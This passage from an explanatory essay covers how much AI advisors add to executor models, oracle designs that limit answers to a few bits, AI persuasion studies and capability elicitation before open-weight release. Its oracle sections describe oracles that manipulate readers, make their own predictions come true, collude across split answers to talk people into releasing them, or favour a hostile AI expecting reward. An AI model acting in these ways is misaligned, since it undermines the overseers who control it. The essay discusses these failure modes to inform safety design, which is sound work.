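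That training is a search cost. With 200 examples, 20 passes and eight versions of the advice per example, training takes 200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 calls to the executor. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained with cheap models.

Anthropic used an advisor that was stronger than the executor and had no special training for the role. In the comparison used above to divide credit, Claude Haiku 4.5 could consult the larger Claude Opus 4.6 while answering 1,266 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Advice raised Haiku's score from 19.7% to 41.2%, which was still 29% below the score of Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, working alone.

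Opus's advice was typically 400 to 700 tokens long, enough to add new information as well as select among Haiku's existing abilities. It could have supplied a fact that Haiku lacked or prompted Haiku to drop a hopeless search. The scores can't distinguish these cases, but two further runs would help, one with Haiku as its own advisor and one in which Haiku receives a standard reminder to reconsider its plan.

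According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, the benefit of an advisor shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. This fits an earlier result in which Sonnet 4.6 gained only 2.7 points from an Opus advisor on a set of programming problems. That comparison is confounded, because Sonnet could reason before answering only when it worked alone.

Newer figures look more impressive, but they compare the pair with the advisor, not with the executor alone, so they don't show how much the advice helped. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that Sonnet 5 with Claude Fable 5 as its advisor came within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, at 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts the pair at about 92% of Fable 5's score, with roughly one consultation per task. If Sonnet 5 could reach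 85% of Fable 5's score without help, the advice would account for only about seven points of that 92%.

A better measure is the share of the gap between executor and advisor that the pair recovers. It is calculated as for small updates, but the starting point is the executor's score when working alone and the target is the advisor's score. If the executor scores 40%, the advisor 60% and the pair 52%, the pair recovers 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) describes a method that learns when an executor should consult a stronger model. On three benchmarks, the method recovered 44 to 81% of the gap at less than half the cost of using the advisor for everything. An analysis of the failures suggests that executors could gain more by using the advice they receive better.

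Executors also differ in how readily they consult the advisor. In Anthropic's tests, a short reminder to do so raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about seven points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. Asawa and colleagues let frontier models decide when to consult a small advisor, and the models rarely did. A low score with an optional advisor may therefore mean that the advice was poor or that the executor seldom requested it.

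Anthropic's tool accepts only advisors that are at least as capable as the executor. This is a sensible default, but a more capable advisor isn't always better. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) tested all 81 pairings of nine models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. One model planned, and the other used search tools to find the answer. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the searching, the pair scored 74.3% with a small model, Ministral 3 8B, as the planner and 31.7% with Opus as the planner too.

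Opus did badly as a planner because it often answered from memory instead of passing the question to the model with the search tools. The result shows that a model's own score is a poor guide to how useful it will be to another model. It doesn't show that the small model gives better advice, because Opus was no longer just an advisor when it answered questions itself.

### Shared rules and facts about one problem

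Advice can contain rules that apply to many problems or facts about a particular problem. An advisor can learn a rule once and reuse it, but it has to find the relevant facts for each problem. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, separated rules from facts by building the advice from parts.

The method starts by running an executor on training problems with several strategies and grading the results. A stronger model then uses the grades and the correct answers to write the advice that would have helped, choosing from a fixed list of recommendations. Simple rules fill in anything the results show directly, such as which strategy scored best. Finally, a small advisor learns to write the same advice from the problem alone, while the executor's weights stay fixed throughout.

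One executor was an agent running on a four-billion-parameter model in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A typical instruction asks for green slim-fit trousers in size xx-large for less than 50 dollars. Across 500 instructions, the share of perfect purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2% with advice, and the average score, which gives partial credit, rose from 54.6 to 63.4.

The agent's main fault was failing to select options such as size and colour. A general reminder to click every required option didn't help, but naming the exact button, such as "xx-large", raised the share of perfect purchases to 19.4% on its own. The rest of the improvement came from advice that the advisor had learned from the executor's past runs.

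The shopper's instruction already states the options word for word, and a simple pattern-matching program can extract them every time. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeating options that were already in the instruction. Having them there wasn't enough for this executor to act on them. A short script that copies the options into a fixed sentence would have the same effect, so this part has a very low specification cost and doesn't need a powerful advisor.

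Advice helped much less when the advisor's input lacked the relevant facts. On BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, accuracy rose only from 40.0% to 43.1%. The most useful facts are the names of the right tables and columns. The advisor received the question and a hint but not the database structure, so it had to guess the same names that the executor was getting wrong.

Results on BIRD also show how hindsight can exaggerate the value of advice. Taking the best of nine recorded attempts at each question, one per strategy, would have added 20.1 points. When Koyluoglu reran each question with its best strategy, the gain was only 11.3 points. Much of the apparent benefit was probably luck, since the best of nine attempts is often best by chance. The trained advisor achieved about 27% of the 11.3-point gain.

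General rules worked well for a stronger executor. A small advisor raised a commercial financial research agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6% on 220 questions. To find out which parts of the advice mattered, Koyluoglu took a separate set of questions, gave the agent advice written with hindsight, and left out one part at a time. The complete advice raised the score on essential points from 63.0% to 69.3%. Without the general recommendations, such as covering every company named in the question equally, the score was 62.6%, slightly lower than with no advice.

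Koyluoglu suggests that a small executor lacks the spare capacity to decide when a general rule applies, whereas a strong one can. This is plausible, but the executors were tested on different tasks, and each result comes from a single run. Koyluoglu also expects advice about a problem to help other executors, and advice about one executor's typical mistakes to help mainly that executor. No one has yet tested this by giving the same advice to another model.

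The clearest example of advice that supplies only a fact comes from Asawa and colleagues. They assigned imaginary users preferred lengths for book and film reviews, between 10 and 1,000 words, and told neither the advisor nor the executor what they were. Specifying one length in this range takes at most ten bits. The executor can already write a review of roughly any length but doesn't know which length a user prefers. The advisor learned the preferences of five users from the rewards, and with its advice, GPT-4o mini scored 0.94 out of 1 as the executor. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the executor, the same advisor raised the score from 0.43 to 0.84.

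With 100 users, GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with a list of everyone's preferences in its prompt, and 0.85 with an advisor that gave it guidance for only the current user. The list contained every fact the executor needed, so much of the advisor's contribution here, as in WebShop, was to pick out the relevant one.

### Noise in place of advice

Advice on the wrong subject seems to have little effect. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed when Asawa and colleagues gave it an advisor trained on review lengths. Noise that still resembles the task can be much more useful.

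In a 2026 post, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 base models prompts that placed examples with random labels before a question. On the Alpaca dataset, the model judged which of two replies to a user was better. A single example with a random label brought its accuracy to within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels.

On GSM8K, the model judged whether a given solution was right. Half of the solutions were wrong, so guessing would give 50%, and without examples the model did little better. Four examples with random labels raised its accuracy to about 61%, and more of these examples didn't help. Sixteen examples with correct labels raised it to about 68%. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require correct labels. The remaining seven points depended on sixteen true-or-false labels, which contain at most 16 bits.

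The experiment randomized only the labels marking which answers were right. The prompts still contained real problems and solutions, and they still showed that the answer should be "True" or "False". Random labels can also make a model less accurate than it is with no examples, as they did when the task was to tell whether a man or a woman had written a blog post.

The executor could also produce most of the useful labels itself. Shrivastava and colleagues had the model label some examples, removed contradictions such as two different answers to one problem that were both marked correct, and put the resulting labeled examples in the prompt for the next round. This recovered 83 to 100% of the gain from prompting with correct labels. In the results so far, the advisor's knowledge of the right answers added very little.

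The results changed when Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000. Correct labels added about ten percentage points, while the methods without correct labels mostly stopped improving or collapsed. The researchers conclude that larger training runs probably teach the model something new. Noise is a useful control because it fails at roughly the point where fine-tuning starts to teach the model new things instead of eliciting what it can already do.

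Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, giving its attempts random scores instead of checking the answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the scores were correct. A random score contains no information about the right answer, so the gain must have come from the model and the training algorithm. They suggest that the algorithm favours whatever the model already tends to do. For this model, that meant reasoning in the form of computer code, which happened to work well. Random scores did little for Llama and OLMo models.

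The suspicion that Qwen models saw such problems in pretraining applies here too. Wu and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed more than half of the problems word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have memorized, only correct scores helped reliably. The random scores may therefore have brought out memorized answers instead of better reasoning.

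This objection is strong, but it only concerns what the training brought out. Remembered answers and a habit of reasoning in code were both already in the weights. Contamination still limits how far the finding extends, because a model that hasn't seen the problems may need correct scores to improve.

### People as executors

People can also be executors, and some of what they need may be hard to put into a message. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with help from AI models or with only the internet. The AI help did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks.

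This trial compared two sources of advice, because people with internet access can also find instructions. The result could mean that the models could provide little beyond what was on the internet, that the novices used the answers poorly, or that the novices lacked practical skills that are hard to learn from text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change the models or the participants. The models were much weaker than current ones, so the result may not hold today.

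Someone who knows only how to move the pieces can play chess as well as a chess program by copying its moves. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so naming one takes about five bits, and a game of 40 moves takes about 200 bits. This is almost exactly the size of the 13-number update to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But most of the ability was already in the executor with the update, while in chess nearly all of it is in the advisor. Replacing the player with another beginner would change little, but replacing the program's moves with random ones would lose the game.

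A player who copies every move has to trust the program. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes an experiment that varies the advisor's aims instead of its skill. The advice comes either from a program that aims to help the player win or from one that aims to make the player lose by giving bad advice that looks good. The player knows the probability of getting each program but not which one is giving the advice.

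The proposal includes several controls. The player chooses a move before seeing the advice and can then only keep it or switch to a suggested one, so any effect of the advice is visible. The opponent is about as strong as the player without advice, and has trained only against players with no advisor. Researchers would also track the player's estimate of its chance of winning, because a player about to lose has no reason to ignore even a suspicious suggestion.

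The main measurement is the lowest probability of a friendly advisor at which the player does better by listening. Miller and colleagues would find it more worrying if players had to ignore advisors with a 40% chance of being friendly than if they had to ignore only those with a chance below 20%. The experiment could also vary message length and let the player ask questions. A deceptive program can send any message a friendly one can, so to be believed, the friendly program may have to suggest moves that the player can recognize as good. The player's own skill would then matter again. Miller and colleagues left building the programs to others, so the experiment remains a design without results.

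### What each comparison supports

| Comparison | Result | What it supports | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One Kalamang advisor with three executors | Similar scores with advice, despite very different starting scores | The advice supplied much of what the weaker executors lacked | Only 50 test examples |
| One tax advisor with two executors | The stronger executor gained more | The executor's ability affects how much advice is worth | Only 25 test problems |
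| Untrained advisor instead of a trained one | Little change or a lower score | The content of the advice matters | None for the tasks tested, but it doesn't separate selecting from teaching |
| Opus advising Haiku on web searches | Score doubled, but stayed below Sonnet's | A strong advisor helps without replacing a capable executor | No run in which Haiku advised itself |
| Small planner instead of Opus | Much higher score | A model's own score doesn't predict its value to another model | Opus often answered instead of advising |
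| Exact shopping options instead of a general reminder | Large gain from the options, none from the reminder | An executor can fail to use information it already has | A single run with one small executor |
| Random labels instead of correct ones | Almost no loss on Alpaca, some loss on GSM8K | Most of the ability was latent, and correct labels added a little | The examples still showed the task |
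| Random rewards instead of correct ones | Large gain for a Qwen model, little for others | The gain came from the executor and the training algorithm | The model had probably memorized part of the test |
| AI help instead of the internet alone for laboratory novices | No significant difference | Advice from those models added little for those people | The cause could be the advice, its use or practical skill |

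## Would limiting what an advisor can say limit what it can bring about?

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It can still influence the world through its answers, just as a chess advisor can make a player lose. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose an answer from a short list.

People first write the list of answers and check that each one is safe to read. The oracle picks one. After a fixed period, people judge how good the answer was and reward the oracle accordingly. The episode then ends, so an oracle that cares only about this reward has no reason to influence anything later.

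An oracle that writes freely could look for the sentence most likely to manipulate its readers, but a low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a fixed list of answers. Even if its designers gave it the wrong goals, the worst it can do is choose the most harmful answer on that list.

The oracle can still make its own predictions come true. Suppose it has to name the bank most likely to fail this month, and earns a reward if that bank fails. If it says nothing, bank A has a 3% chance of failing and bank B has 1%. Naming A would raise A's chance to 4%, but naming B would start a run on B and raise its chance to 60%. The oracle earns more by naming B. A question avoids this problem if its best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it:

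argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)]

Here R(o′) is the reward for answer o′, o is the answer the oracle actually gives, and ∅ is a blank answer. Argmax gives the answer with the highest expected reward. People see a blank on the left side and o′ on the right. The bank question fails this test because the left side gives A and the right side gives B.

The argument about rewards also assumes that training produces an oracle that pursues only the current reward. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that several policies can fit the same data equally well and behave differently afterwards. For example, one might predict what will really happen, while another predicts what would happen in a hypothetical world. The short list protects more reliably than the reward because it doesn't depend on the oracle's objective.

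### The price in usefulness

In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles, and acknowledged the drawbacks of the restrictions. People can no longer ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify what they mean. The list must also already contain a good answer, so someone other than the oracle has to think of it.

An oracle that can only pick from a short list can still answer useful questions. In Armstrong's example, a funder must choose among a million research projects. The oracle names one team, the funder picks another at random, and both receive money for a year. The oracle is rewarded if judges then prefer its choice. Naming one of a million teams takes only about 20 bits, so a list that is "short" in this sense can be far too long for anyone to read in full.

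A stricter design reduces the answer to one bit. People choose a mathematical statement, the AI looks for a proof, and a simple program reports whether the proof is valid and then destroys it, so nobody reads anything the AI wrote. If the checker works, the AI can't produce a false "yes", although it can withhold a valid proof. Critics accept that this might be safe, but object that nobody has explained how such answers would protect the world from less restricted AI systems.

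### The same ten bits for three executors

One suggested question for the contest was where to find the most serious bug in a program. The oracle would choose a file and a type of bug, and experts would look there. With 256 files and four types, there are 1,024 possible answers, so each answer takes ten bits.

Suppose the oracle gives the same correct answer to three executors. Without it, an executor that checks the possibilities in random order needs about 512 checks on average. The speeds and consequences here are made up:

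| Executor | Average search without the answer | What happens with the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person who can't program | Would not recognize the bug | Nothing |
| Expert team, two checks a day | About 256 working days | The team repairs the program and reviews the change before releasing it |
| AI agent with tools, one check a minute | About 8.5 hours | The agent writes a repair and installs it on a million computers the same day |

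The ten-bit cap limits the advisor to choosing among at most 1,024 outcomes in every row, but it doesn't limit how much each outcome changes. By the counting bound, ten bits can make success at most 1,024 times as likely as random messages would, so the advisor can't help a person who would have no chance of success with random messages.

The agent has the greatest effect, but the advice saves it much less time than it saves the team, because the agent could have found the bug by itself overnight. A large effect is therefore poor evidence that the advisor is powerful, since the executor may just be fast and have access to many machines.

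The damage from a false answer also depends on who receives it. The person still does nothing, and the team wastes half a day on a file that works. An agent that trusts the answer and skips the check may rewrite good code on a million computers. The operators could make this arrangement safer without changing the oracle by requiring the agent to test each repair and wait for approval.

### Many questions and one list

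Limiting the length of each answer does not limit how much information an advisor can provide in total. A hundred ten-bit answers provide 1,000 bits, enough to distinguish about 10³⁰¹ sequences of answers. At the rate at which Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia, 1,000 bits can encode roughly 1,400 characters of English. Twenty-one ten-bit answers could specify the 208-bit update to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 103 could specify a 1,024-bit prime factor.

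Answers to unrelated questions can combine into a message, though they normally don't. Suppose people consider five bits the longest safe message and have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is harmless alone, but nobody has checked all 1,024 combinations. If both oracles are rewarded only at the end, they could cooperate to produce a combination that persuades the reader to release them.

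The proposed remedy is to check the first half and settle its reward before the second oracle starts. This works only for questions whose parts people can check separately. It removes the oracles' reason to cooperate, as long as each cares only about its own episode. It doesn't change the number of bits, because people remember earlier answers and use them to decide what to ask next. An oracle with longer-term aims could still use the whole sequence.

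The count must also include everything else the oracle controls. If it can choose when to answer, and people can distinguish 1,024 different delays, each reply carries another ten bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed time closes this channel.

Whoever writes the list helps steer the outcome. If there are about a billion possible plans, or 30 bits of choice, and the author lists 1,024 of them, the author has removed 20 bits of choice and left 10 to the oracle. If all 1,024 plans are versions of the same project, the author has decided almost everything that matters. If another AI writes the list, the cap applies only to the final choice from it, and people also have to worry about that AI's goals.

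Checking that the answers are safe to read is not enough when each answer names an action. Another contest proposal was to let the oracle choose a course of action from a list and reward it later for the results. A reply in the discussion of *Contest* describes a case in which a hostile AI is about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle might recommend a different action if it expects the hostile AI to take over and give it the maximum reward. Every action on the list could look reasonable, and the harm would come from choosing the wrong one. Whoever wrote the list would have to judge the consequences of each action, which may be what people needed the oracle for.

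### Are systems that only give advice safer?

The best argument for limited advisors is that a ten-bit answer can't contain a long plan or a computer program, however capable the advisor is. Advice also depends on an executor to carry it out, and a weak executor fails to use much of it, as untrained networks did with prompts for grade-school math. People who receive advice can ask for a second opinion or do nothing, but an AI that acts by itself gives them no such opportunity.

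The main counterargument is that the executor need not be weak, or even human. In 2026, it may be an AI agent that runs software and acts on an answer before anyone reads it. One submission to Armstrong's contest shows how easily an oracle can become part of an agent. It proposed asking an oracle to predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, then carrying out the recommendation automatically. The oracle would still only answer questions, but the whole system would act, and its safety would depend on the oracle, the committee and whatever carries out the actions.

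An advisor can also influence people by persuading them. Instructions help people do what they already want to do, whereas persuasion can change what they want. For example, a person who is able to give an AI access to a bank account may refuse to do so. If an argument changes their mind, the AI gets access even though the person has gained no new ability.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in written conversations about British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved their ratings by 13.9 points on average. Elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after about eight hours of coaching.

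The effect extended to behaviour in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested something close to a bandwidth cap. They cut the AI's replies from an average of 294 words, sent almost instantly, to about 55 words, sent after a 92-second delay. This cut the AI's text in a typical conversation from about 1,900 words to 350. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters. Removing more than 80% of the words removed only about 30% of the effect. The experiment changed length and speed together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

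This is probably because longer replies contain more factual claims. The cap reduced the number of claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, so false claims may persuade people too.

These results count against giving an untrustworthy advisor free text, even in short replies. They are much weaker evidence about low-bandwidth oracles. The AI's 350 words still amount to about 1,500 bits, and the AI could choose any words. A ten-bit choice from a checked list can't deliver a series of tailored arguments unless whoever wrote the list included them.

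Most of the effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants the researchers contacted again after a median of ten months. This is reassuring about lasting changes in opinion, but less so about decisions that are hard to reverse, because a person may need to be convinced only briefly to grant an AI more access or agree to lift its cap.

On balance, a strict cap on message length does make an advisor safer if the executor stays the same. Knowing that a system only gives advice is much weaker assurance, because this limits neither the length of the message nor the power of whoever acts on it. A safety assessment of an advisor should therefore include its executors and be repeated when they improve.

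### What a model doesn't do by default

When someone tries to get dangerous help from a model, the person who writes the prompt is the advisor and the model is the executor. If a few bits are enough to bring out an ability, its absence in normal use provides little reassurance. Finding the right prompt may be hard, but once one person has found it, others can reuse it.

Suppose each of a million users independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a prompt that works. Almost every user will fail, but the chance that all of them fail is

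(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.005%

Once one user finds a prompt that works, the rest can copy it, so the average user's success rate is the wrong thing to measure.

To give a model an ability it lacks, someone has to collect suitable data and train the model, which is why Donoway and colleagues describe the barrier as higher and more predictable. People can copy the finished adapter too, so the barrier lasts only until someone first succeeds. But a developer can estimate how much data and expertise that first success would take, whereas someone might stumble on a short prompt at any time.

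The categories can also change. A model needs much less information for a task once it has learned the skills involved, so an update that adds a harmless skill could reduce the information needed for a dangerous task that depends on that skill. A test result for one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways for developers to look for hidden abilities. They can prompt a version of the model that tries to help with every request, which lets them test many abilities with one model. They can also fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. This is a more demanding test of a single ability, so failure after serious fine-tuning is better evidence that the model lacks the ability than failure after a few prompts. Whether such tests show the most that outsiders could achieve depends largely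 on how the testers' labour and skill compare with the outsiders'.

Because measured specification costs are only upper bounds, testers can't prove that no short message works. They can only report how hard they searched, for example that no prompt or adapter under 10,000 bits raised the score above 20% in 100,000 attempts. This is more informative than reporting that the model failed the test, because readers can compare the search with one an outsider could carry out.

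*Bits That Count* suggests using excess description length to find out which abilities people might easily unlock in models already in use. Donoway and colleagues also raise the open question of whether early training could predict a model's final performance. If it could, testers could estimate the limit of a dangerous ability without training a model to reach it.

### Open weights

The distinction matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a harmful prompt once it becomes known and withdraw the model. After publication, nobody can recall the copies, and outsiders can use adapters as well as prompts and keep searching for as long as they like.

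Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose judging a release by I(T_δ; θ), the information that the model contains about a dangerous task. This compares the new model with having no model. People who might misuse a new release can already download others, so a more relevant quantity would be

C(T_δ | θ_old) − C(T_δ | θ_old, θ_new)

where θ_old stands for all the models already public and θ_new for the new one. Suppose the shortest program for some task takes a billion bits without any model, 6,000 with the public ones and 5,000 when the new one is available too. The new model contains nearly a billion bits of information about the task, yet publishing it saves only 1,000.

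A small saving in bits could still matter if the new model made the search much easier or the program much faster to run. Testers can't measure the saving directly, but they could give a team the same budget twice, first with only the old models and then with the new one included, and compare what the team achieves.

Testers should also examine the exact version the developer intends to publish. Post-training can greatly shorten the message needed to bring out an ability, so testing only the pretrained version could overstate the information an outsider would need. For dangerous tasks, developers usually train models to refuse, which may lengthen the message again. But a model that refuses may still have the ability, and if the developer also publishes the pretrained version, outsiders can use whichever version makes the task easier.
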